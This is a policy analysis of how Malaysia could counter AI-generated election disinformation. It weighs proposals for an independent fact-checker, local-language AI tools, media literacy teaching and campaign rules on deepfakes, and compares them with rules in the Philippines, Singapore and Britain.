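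At least one newspaper now checks election rumours before a campaign begins. In September 2026, The Star's *QuickCheck* (2026) checked a viral message that the Melaka state assembly had dissolved and an election was near. During the Johor state election in July 2026, the new Malaysian Media Council helped newsrooms expose forged news reports, but its chair said the council was "not an arbiter of political truth", according to Bernama's *Johor Election* (2026). Neither effort checks whether candidates' claims are true.

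### An independent fact-checker

Jalli and Jamaluddin's first recommendation is a non-partisan fact-checking body that works all year and checks both candidates' statements and social media posts. It would be unaffiliated with the state or any party but would work with the Election Commission, civil society and scholars.

They answer critics who think fact-checking is useless by citing Porter and Wood (2021), who ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, the researchers showed the fact-checks to participants directly, while JomCheck's main difficulty was reaching people. A new body would need to solve that problem, perhaps by supplying its work to broadcasters and WhatsApp channels that already have an audience.

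Jalli and Jamaluddin do not say who would pay for the body. Grants alone would leave it in the same position as JomCheck and many other fact-checkers. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, 76 per cent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Grants had overtaken Meta as the largest average source of income. Platform funding can also end quickly. Meta began withdrawing from its fact-checking programme in January 2025, starting in the United States. In *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, Francisco (2026) describes how the withdrawal hit a Mongolian organisation that had depended on Meta for most of its revenue.

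Government money might be steadier, but it gives ministers leverage. The Media Council, a statutory body meant to let the press regulate itself, is a useful precedent. During the parliamentary debate, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, estimated that the council would need RM3 million to RM5 million a year at first, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dewan Rakyat passes media council bill* (2025). Khoo Poay Tiong, an MP from the governing coalition, asked why the government would provide this case by case instead of as a fixed budget item. The funding method would matter more for a fact-checker, because a minister it had just contradicted could hold up the next payment.

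Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, draws its funding from several sources. Its income in 2025 was about £3.05 million, of which individual donors gave 14 per cent and Meta 11 per cent. It names everyone who gives more than £25,000 and allows funders no say in editorial decisions. Its budget is more than three times the top estimate for the Media Council, and a Malaysian body would be unlikely to raise as much from the public. It would be more realistic for parliament to set a grant several years in advance and for the body to supplement it with private donations, which would be published, with a cap on any one donor's share.

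Appointments raise the same problem. Two of the Media Council's 21 board members represent the government, which Teo called a very small percentage. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in its publication *Malaysia* that the minister appoints these two and that they have full voting powers. Another coalition MP, Hassan Karim, pointed out that the Bar Council manages without government representatives.

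Two seats on a board of 21 would seldom decide a vote, but they would damage a body whose job is to contradict politicians, because the opposition could cite them every time a ruling went against it. A better precedent is the election of other Media Council members by industry representatives, as reported in The Vibes' *Media council to strengthen press ethics and accountability, minister says*. Associations of journalists, lawyers and academics could elect a fact-checker's board in a similar way. Full Fact's cross-party board of trustees would be harder to copy in Malaysia, where parties change coalition partners between elections. Whoever sits on the board, the body should employ its own staff, because academics on loan from a public university would remain subject to the university's disciplinary rule.

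The link with the Election Commission is hard to reconcile with all this. Jalli and Jamaluddin think it would improve trust in electoral bodies and act as a check on how elections are run. One organisation would struggle to do both, because a partner that depends on the Commission's goodwill has a reason not to criticise it. The Commission is also a state institution. The King appoints its members after consulting the other Malay rulers, but generally acts on the prime minister's advice.

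Fact-checkers have to cooperate with the Commission to some extent, because it holds the authoritative facts about procedure. When fake results of the Johor election spread on polling day, the Commission could point out that counting would not start until 5 pm, as Business Today's *Social Media Goes Viral With Fake Johor Election Results* (2026) reported. Claims about "ghost voters", one of Jalli and Jamaluddin's examples of unsupported allegations, are harder to check because the Commission is both the best source of evidence and the institution under suspicion. A fact-checker that only repeated its denial would not convince anyone who doubted the Commission.

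The Philippines has a closer arrangement. The fact-checking organisation VERA Files has agreed to name a contact person for urgent verification requests from a state cybercrime agency, according to Newsbytes.PH's *CICC taps VERA Files to strengthen fact-checking vs disinformation* (2026). This probably speeds up work on scams, but during an election such requests would let officials influence which claims get checked first. A Malaysian body could take data from the Commission under a published agreement, but refuse its money, give its requests no priority and keep the right to fact-check the Commission itself. This would be compatible with independence, though the partnership would be more limited than Jalli and Jamaluddin seem to have in mind.

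### AI tools for Malaysian languages

Fact-checkers in Indonesia and the Philippines told Jalli and Jamaluddin that they cannot keep up with the volume of false posts, many of them in local languages. The second remedy is therefore to invest in AI tools that can process Malaysian languages and dialects.

Fact-checkers already use AI to transcribe speech, translate, summarise documents, search and analyse images, according to a University of Washington study. Researchers have also studied claim matching, in which a language model compares a new post with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. If a rumour returns in different words, or in Tamil instead of Malay, the system can retrieve the earlier verdict so that fact-checkers don't have to repeat the work. Forensic tools can help expose deepfakes by checking a file or its metadata for signs of manipulation.

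Transcription would be particularly useful for checking candidates' statements, many of which they make at rallies and never write down. According to GIJN, the Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa has a system that monitors radio programmes, transcribes them and extracts verifiable claims. A Malaysian version could process hours of campaign speeches if it could transcribe speakers who switch between Malay, English and a regional dialect.

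Jalli and Jamaluddin are more doubtful about letting AI decide what is true. They say AI's ability to verify contentious claims in real time is still developing, that people must judge which sources are authentic, and that AI performs worse in smaller languages and where meaning depends on context. Forensic detection also has limits, and Celine Samson of VERA Files calls commercial AI detectors "unreliable" when used on their own.

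Their case for local models draws on an argument Jalli made in The Conversation in January 2024. Jalli wrote that AI systems trained on Western-centric data overlook or misrepresent the region's languages, skin tones and cultures, while people assume their output is neutral. Jalli's examples include face recognition and an Indonesian job-recommendation system that excluded women from some openings because of historical bias in its data. Jalli called for better representation in datasets and more local involvement in building AI.

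The argument applies fairly well to fact-checking, although none of those examples involves it. During GE15, people used "Hoi Ya Hoi", a phrase from a pop song about corruption, to accuse candidates of corruption. A model that recognised the words but not the reference to the song would miss the accusation. The Indonesian hiring case points to a limit of the remedy, however, because the bias there came from local history. A model trained on Malaysian posts would learn Malaysian prejudices, including the hostility towards Chinese Malaysians that Jalli found on TikTok.

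Malaysia now has some AI tools to build on. YTL AI Labs, a Malaysian company, launched the Malay-focused language model ILMU in August 2025, and AI Singapore's SEA-LION family of open models also covers Malay. General-purpose chatbots have improved too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports surprisingly good results, although DuckDuckGo, one of the companies involved, objected that the queries were unlike normal use. Foreign propaganda is also relatively easy to check if journalists have already debunked it in English, whereas a model may find nothing reliable online about a rumour concerning a state assembly candidate in Kelantan.

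The Malaysian government's own AI chatbot has given false information. Wong (2026), in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, recalls that in August 2025 the chatbot on the MyGOV service said that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, was a former chief minister of Johor and that a senior civil servant was a famous Filipino actor and model. The government disabled it the same day. A new version released about a year later still made mistakes.

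The MCMC's Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant, AIFA, is closer to what Jalli and Jamaluddin propose. The commission launched it on WhatsApp in January 2025, and it received 57,782 queries in its first month, according to The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025). JomCheck's 120 tips are far fewer, even allowing for people who were only trying out the chatbot. AIFA works in Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil, with more limited support for Kadazan-Dusun and Iban, according to Najib's *Combating scams and disinformation* (2025).

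But AIFA draws its answers from official sources such as Sebenarnya.my. If Sebenarnya.my does not check politicians' claims, AIFA can retrieve little about those claims except the government's own account. Radzi Razak of the journalists' group Gerakan Media Merdeka warned that a state-run chatbot could play down some issues or label legitimate criticism as fake news, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025). Najib, a member of the DAP, which is part of the government, expects any pro-government bias to go viral and draw scrutiny. Public scrutiny would probably catch a glaring error, but users can't easily notice when the chatbot is merely unhelpful on a question.

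Jalli and Jamaluddin's safeguards address part of this problem. They want the government and private companies to fund local startups that have no ties to the state or a party, with transparent and impartial oversight of the grants and the tools' development. Independent political observers and media professionals would contribute data. Jalli and Jamaluddin do not say who would appoint the overseers or what would happen after launch, including who would decide which sources a tool may use. A letter in Malaysiakini about AIFA fills in some of the detail by proposing an oversight body drawn from several sectors, which could also settle disputes about the chatbot's answers.

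VERA Files instead built SEEK, a chatbot that draws on its own 17-year archive of journalism. More than 70 people tried it in a closed test in August 2025, and 82 per cent of respondents said they would recommend it, though this measures satisfaction rather than accuracy. The design depends on an archive, and Malaysia has no comparable store of independent political fact-checks, so the proposed body would have to be set up before the tools, or at least start work at the same time. Grants for language models alone would produce software with very little to match claims against.

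### Teaching people to judge what they see

The third remedy is education, because even a well-funded fact-checker would reach only some of the claims voters meet. Jalli and Jamaluddin found few media literacy initiatives in Malaysia in 2024. They want media and information literacy to become a key subject from primary school to university, with age-appropriate lessons on critical thinking, digital skills, fact-checking techniques and how misinformation spreads. Older adults would learn through workshops in libraries and community centres, and online.

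In their RSIS commentary, Sagun-Trajano and Jalli call for public education in AI, which they want librarians to help provide. They hope trained people will pass on what they learn. They also want the public to understand how knowledge is produced, beyond learning to spot a strange hand in a picture. That broader aim seems wise, because visual clues go out of date as image generators improve. In *AI, disinformation, and democracy in Malaysia*, Jalli (2025) also recommends making AI literacy part of media education.

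Libraries can run such programmes. De Brasdefer's *Libraries at the Frontline of Equitable AI Literacy* describes an exhibition and workshops on AI that toured 10 European countries over 18 months. The tour's reach does not show whether visitors became better at judging information.

Trials of media literacy lessons have had mixed results. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved participants' ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5 per cent in a US sample and by 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians online. The gain was still measurable several weeks later in the United States but not in India. The tips had no effect in a sample from a largely rural part of northern India.

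More media literacy training does not necessarily make people better at identifying misinformation. Badrinathan (2021) tested an hour of in-person training in an experiment with 1,224 participants in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 election. On average, the training did not improve people's ability to identify misinformation, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side.

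A much longer course in the same state worked. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) assigned some of 13,500 students in 583 villages to a four-month curriculum on health misinformation. These students became significantly better at telling true from false information. Four months after the course, the improvement had lasted and extended to political claims, and their parents had improved too. The two Bihar trials differed in more than length, since one taught adults about politics during an election and the other taught teenagers about health. Still, the results support Jalli and Jamaluddin's plan for a school subject over one-off workshops, and suggest that the workshops for older adults are the weaker part of their plan.

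The closest evidence to Malaysia comes from Indonesia, where Facciani, Apriliawati and Weninger (2024) tested Gali Fakta, an online game that teaches players to recognise false information. Players were less willing to share false headlines than non-players. Games are cheap and would be easy to adapt into Malay, but a single session is weak evidence of what players will do months later in a family chat group.

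The finding about ruling-party supporters also supports Sagun-Trajano and Jalli's warning against the stereotype of the "dumb voter". They say it marginalises poorer and less educated people and helps populist leaders, and they point out that chief executives have fallen for simple voice deepfakes. The survey of Indonesian voters suggested that partisanship can mislead educated people too. A course that treats false belief as a lack of intelligence would therefore misjudge the problem and probably annoy the people it most needs to reach.

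Malaysia's most visible recent effort targets the general public. Alongside its 2026 election pilot, the Media Council ran a campaign with the slogan "Who said it? What's the source?", according to The Star's *Johor, Negri polls will test Malaysian Media Council's election initiative, says Nallini* (2026). Asking these questions is a good habit to teach, and people can do it with a deepfake without any technical skill. But a slogan is an even lighter intervention than the list of tips that failed in rural India.

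The council works with the government's Community Communications Department, J-Kom, among other partners, to take verified information to local communities. J-Kom's director-general has promised firmer action against fake news that could harm the government's image, according to The Sun's *JKOM to take a firmer, proactive stance against fake news*, so voters have reason to ask the slogan's question about J-Kom's information too.

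## Election rules for AI in Malaysia's next general election

Fact-checkers and school lessons can do little about a fake that appears two days before a vote, so Jalli also wants rules for the campaign. The latest version of this argument starts with PMX AI, a digital double of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim that he launched on 18 July 2026. It looks and sounds like him and answers the public's questions on WhatsApp. The technology company Zetrix AI built it as an initiative of Anwar's party, Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR), and trained it on his speeches, writings and policy record.

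PMX AI was meant to help people use government services. Its builder said it would also gather voters' concerns and views, according to CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026). In Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the Ballot?*, Jalli argues that the product blurs the line between public service and party campaigning.

The chatbot went offline a day after its launch, as users shared its odd replies, according to SoyaCincau's *PMX AI goes offline amid viral chatbot responses* (2026). It was still offline on 21 September, when Kamarulzaman and Morden reported in *Error 404* (2026) that neither PKR nor Zetrix would tell them the terms of their agreement. Zetrix also runs online services linked to the road transport and immigration departments. Sum Dek Joe, a policy spokesperson for the group Bersama, saw nothing wrong with the chatbot but objected that the public did not know what it cost or who had paid for it. Labelling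 the chatbot as AI would not address that objection, since few people would mistake it for the person it imitates. Voters would need to know who funds the service and who keeps their messages.

### A two-week campaign

Malaysian campaigns typically last about two weeks and officials count the ballots quickly, which leaves little time to correct a convincing fake. Jalli points to recent deepfakes of Anwar and of the king, Sultan Ibrahim, and to losses from online scams, which rose from RM1.57 billion in 2024 to RM2.97 billion in 2025. The scam figures are weak evidence about elections. Jalli concedes that they do not show how much was lost to deepfakes, and losses slowed to RM830 million in the first five months of 2026.

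Recent political events support the worry better. Campaigners in the Johor state election of July 2026 relied heavily on AI for posters and memes, according to The Star's *AI hits the campaign trail* (2026). In September, the AI company Anthropic exposed an alleged influence operation aimed at Malaysia that used about 1,000 fake X accounts and an invented news outlet. Anthropic linked it to an Istanbul company that sells such services, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The accounts may not have reached many voters, but someone was apparently willing to pay to influence Malaysian opinion.

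Jalli wrote amid speculation about a snap election in late 2026 or 2027. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has not called one. On 25 November 2026 he said that the next general election (GE16) must take place before February 2028 and suggested a date before or after National Day, 31 August 2027, according to The Star's *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar* (2026).

The government's general AI law may not be ready before the election. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the AI Governance Bill as nearly complete, yet it was still at the pre-drafting stage when public consultation began on 10 July 2026. By September he expected to table it in the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). If he tables it in March and the country votes in August, parliament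 and the ministry will have about five months to pass the law, write the detailed rules and bring them into force.

In July 2026, Jalli found no publicly announced election rules on synthetic media, and the Election Commission appears to have issued none since. In *Preparing for election campaigns in the age of AI* (Zainul, 2026), the policy analyst Harris Zainul proposed using state elections to refine the country's response before the general election. At least two of those elections have passed. Late in the Melaka campaign in November, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, was still asking voters to share only verified content, according to The Star's *Melaka polls* (2026).

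### What existing laws cover

Several Malaysian laws could apply to a deepfake of a candidate, though legislators wrote none of them for that purpose. The Sedition Act 1948 punishes words that tend to stir up hostility between races or contempt for the Malay rulers. Prosecutors could use it against an inflammatory fake, but it applies whether or not a recording is genuine. The Defamation Act 1957 covers fakes that damage a candidate's reputation, but not flattering ones such as the Arabic speech in Indonesia. The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 covers some false content online, and the MCMC can ask platforms to remove unlawful posts, but only after they appear.

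Jalli and Jamaluddin complained in 2024 that the authorities apply these laws too slowly. Their example is a defamation suit by the former health minister Dzulkefly Ahmad against the former prime minister Najib Razak, who had accused him of nepotism. Dzulkefly filed it in 2021, and the court set the trial for June 2024. A whole general election took place in between. (They also list the Cyber Security Bill 2024 among the laws against disinformation, but it protects critical computer systems and has little to do with what people post.)

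At the MCMC's request, service providers took down 713 deepfakes of party leaders between January 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to Berita Harian's *713 kandungan imej deepfake babit pemimpin parti politik M’sia diturunkan penyedia khidmat* (2026). They removed 13,883 deepfakes of all kinds between January 2024 and October 2026, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026). These totals suggest that Malaysia already has a working procedure for removing fakes, and one civil suit does not show that every legal response is slow. However, the totals don't show how long each removal took, which matters most in a short campaign, or how many of the 713 were jokes. Malaysia also lacks a quick and credible way to tell voters what is true.

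Malaysia has twice tried to ban false news. An UMNO-led government passed the Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before a general election, and police investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, under the act during the campaign. A 2021 emergency ordinance punished false claims about Covid-19 and the state of emergency. In a 2025 paper, Jalli wrote that the broad definitions and political use of both measures had raised serious concerns about free expression. Neither is still in force, but Jalli sees similar dynamics under the Sedition, Defamation and Communications and Multimedia Acts.

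The newer laws are more relevant to AI-generated election disinformation. The Online Safety Act 2025 requires platforms to reduce users' exposure to listed harms such as fraud, harassment and child sexual abuse material, but the list does not include false election claims as such. The Cybercrime Bill 2026 would create offences involving deepfakes and computer-related forgery. According to Jalli, prosecutors would have to prove intent, purpose and consequence. It is reasonable to require this before sending anyone to prison, but a court could hardly settle these questions in the last week of a campaign.

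The AI Governance Bill would give developers and deployers of AI duties that depend on how much control they have over a system. Gobind calls it a preventive layer on top of existing laws against deepfakes, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). He told parliament that it would also let the government collect reports of AI incidents, look for patterns and improve safeguards "from time to time", according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). This could help over several elections, but not in time for a candidate with three days left before the vote.

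The Election Offences Act 1954 does not mention AI, and Jalli thinks it unclear whether a deepfake could lead to proceedings for electoral misconduct. The Act may already cover some deepfakes, because it makes it a corrupt practice to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result. A court might well accept a fake confession as such a statement. A fake endorsement, or a video that makes a candidate look more pious than he is, would be harder to bring under this provision.

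None of these laws covers the practical questions Jalli raises: whether a party may circulate an AI-generated video of its own leader, whether an AI-made smear must carry a label, and whether the Election Commission or the MCMC decides if a clip that goes viral in the final 48 hours is misleading voters.

### Party instructions and voter data

In 2024 Jalli and Jamaluddin proposed that the Commission give every contesting party strict instructions on AI. The instructions would cover ethical use, voters' privacy and manipulation, and would limit the use of personal data for targeted political messages. A party that broke the limits would face penalties under the Personal Data Protection Act, which, as amended in 2024, allows fines of up to RM1 million and prison terms of up to three years.

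This enforcement plan probably fails under current law. The Act applies to personal data processed "in respect of commercial transactions", and it exempts the federal and state governments. A party that sorts voters by age and religion and sends each group a different message is not selling them anything. The Act protects political opinions as sensitive data, but with the same commercial limit. The Act could cover a broker who sells phone numbers to a party, and perhaps a party's own merchandise sales, but it is unlikely to cover ordinary campaigning.

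The Commission cannot extend the Act to political parties by referring to it in its instructions. Parliament could extend the Act itself or add a separate duty on voter data to election law. The second option may be easier, since it could apply only to campaigns without changing the rules for clubs and charities.

The gap matters for PMX AI because people who write to it on WhatsApp disclose a phone number and, quite possibly, a political complaint. If PKR used those messages to decide whom to canvass, it would be micro-targeting with data that people may have thought they were giving to the government. Nobody has reported that PKR did so. Jalli and Jamaluddin claim that AI-driven targeting manipulates people more effectively than broad propaganda. That claim is contested, but the privacy problem exists whether or not the targeted messages work.

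### Disclosure, reporting and a new offence

The July 2026 proposals are more specific. In the Fulcrum article, Jalli wants the Commission and the MCMC to jointly require disclosure when AI has generated or manipulated campaign material. The requirement is meant to stop voters being misled about where political content comes from, whether it is authentic or what it is worth as evidence, and is not aimed at memes, parody or routine edits.

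This improves on Jalli's 2024 proposal with Wihardja to label all AI-made political content. The Indonesian case showed the limits of that proposal. After Johor, a rule without exemptions would have put a notice on a large share of the posters. But the exemptions need definitions. If a campaign uses AI to dub a candidate's real speech into Tamil, the words are authentic but the voice is AI-generated. Under Jalli's test, the campaign should probably disclose this, because a listener might think the candidate speaks Tamil. Brightening the background of a photograph should not require disclosure. Parody is harder to classify, since someone can cut off the caption and pass it on as real.

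Because covert operators will not disclose anything, Jalli proposes a public channel where voters and parties could report suspected deepfakes. The channel would preserve the content and its metadata, such as the upload time, and trigger immediate action by the platform or a later investigation. The Commission, the MCMC, platforms, fact-checkers and parties would work together to check where clips came from, apply emergency labels, escalate cases to platforms and issue public clarifications.

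Finally, Jalli wants Malaysia to examine whether the Election Offences Act should cover malicious synthetic impersonation, including deepfakes that misrepresent opponents or falsely promote candidates. Covering false promotion would close the gap for deepfakes that flatter a candidate. The word "malicious" would need careful definition, because a supporter who makes such a deepfake may mean no harm to anyone.

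### A fake clip 48 hours before polling

In this invented example, polling opens at 8 am on a Saturday. At 8 am on the Thursday before, an anonymous TikTok account posts a 40-second video in which a candidate in a close race appears to promise a developer the land under a village in return for money. She never said it. By noon, people are forwarding the clip on WhatsApp.

Under present law, she can go to the police and complain to the MCMC. The police do investigate election content. Before the Melaka vote, they received two reports about posts concerning the DAP and investigated material on TikTok (Mulup 2026, *PRN Melaka*). Even if TikTok removes the video on Thursday evening, the WhatsApp copies remain, and no official has the job of telling voters that the clip is fake. Her own denial sounds like any other politician's. She cannot easily sue an anonymous account, and any prosecution or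 election petition will come after the result.

Under Jalli's mechanism, a party worker reports the clip on Thursday morning. The reporting channel saves a copy with its metadata, so deleting the post does not destroy the evidence. TikTok adds an emergency label while fact-checkers compare the video with older footage and the candidate's diary. By evening, the Commission and the MCMC announce that the clip is fake and explain how they know. Broadcasters and worried relatives can share the announcement for the remaining day and a half, and the police have the file. Jalli sets no deadlines, so these times are optimistic guesses.

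The main benefit is the explanation, which people can share in WhatsApp groups that the label doesn't reach. But a candidate who had really made the promise would also report the recording as a deepfake, and an emergency label would then cast doubt on a true story until the polls closed. Before anyone has checked the clip, the label should therefore say only that it is disputed. Jalli also asks which of the two agencies should decide in the last 48 hours but gives the job to both, which risks deadlock.

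Britain's Electoral Commission is developing a more modest measure, an AI system to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The commission's chief executive cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, appeared to withdraw and announce that the vote was cancelled. Because this approach leaves the rebuttal to the candidate, it carries less risk of official error but lacks the authority of an official finding.

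### The Philippines and Singapore

Jalli's model is Resolution No. 11064, which the Philippine Commission on Elections (COMELEC) issued for the elections of May 2025. It required disclosure of AI in campaign materials and also covered deepfakes, fake accounts and bots. Jalli calls the resolution a "tested template", while admitting that enforcement was imperfect and that civil society groups objected to its registration requirements and its effects on speech.

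Jalli's assessment of the COMELEC resolution is generous, given that it includes no figures for how many campaigns disclosed their use of AI, how many COMELEC penalised or how quickly it dealt with complaints. Without them, the resolution is good evidence that an election commission can issue such rules in time for a vote, but not that the rules work. COMELEC has a constitutional power to investigate and prosecute election offences. Malaysia's Election Commission does not prosecute, so it would depend on the police and the public prosecutor to enforce a rule copied from COMELEC's.

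Singapore offers a closer model for the impersonation offence. In October 2024, its parliament banned online election advertising that uses AI or other digital tools to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not, whether the portrayal is favourable or unfavourable. The ban runs from the day the government issues the writ of election until polls close, and it first applied in the May 2025 general election. The Fulcrum article mentions Singapore only for its framework on AI agents.

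A candidate who wants a clip taken down must declare that it is false, and knowingly making a false declaration is an offence. This partly addresses the problem of politicians dismissing genuine recordings as fake, because lying to have one removed carries a legal risk. The ban also does not require proof of malice. However, it is so broad that a realistic avatar that says new things in a candidate's voice, as PMX AI was meant to, might well be unlawful during a Singaporean campaign even if the candidate approved it. Malaysia could instead allow such avatars with the candidate's consent and clear disclosure, which would answer the first of Jalli's practical questions.

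### Could the rules be turned on critics?

In 2024, Jalli and Jamaluddin called for more agile moderation, stricter penalties and faster legal proceedings against deliberate falsehood. A government that wanted to silence opponents would want much the same measures. The 2018 investigation of Mahathir shows how a government can target an opponent during a campaign. Slow proceedings at least give a defendant time to respond.

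They reply that the measures must be balanced with freedom of expression and tied to harms already defined in law. Some of those definitions, however, are too vague. The 2026 proposals offer better protection by exempting parody and giving civil society and rival parties a part in the process. The impersonation offence is also narrower than a fake-news law, under which officials judge whether claims about the government are true and are tempted to prefer their own version. For the impersonation offence, investigators need to determine whether a person really said or did what a recording shows, which they can often do.

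UMNO, whose government passed the 2018 Act, now wants impartial enforcement on political AI. *Manipulasi AI dalam politik, UMNO mahu penguatkuasaan tanpa pilih kasih* (Kamaludin, 2026) reports that the party says it respects the public's right to criticise leaders if the criticism is based on facts. The same condition made the old law dangerous, because someone in authority had to decide which criticism was factual.

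Jalli's design risks favouritism. The MCMC answers to Fahmi, who is also PKR's information chief, as Kamarulzaman and Morden note, and the prime minister influences appointments to the Election Commission. Both bodies that would judge a deepfake of Anwar, or a complaint about PMX AI, therefore have ties to his government. The campaign mechanism also lacks the judicial oversight that Jalli wanted in the communications law. A High Court judge on call during the campaign could review contested labels and removals within a day. The agencies could also publish every decision and name the party it affected, so that voters could check whether they treat the opposition's complaints the same as the government's.
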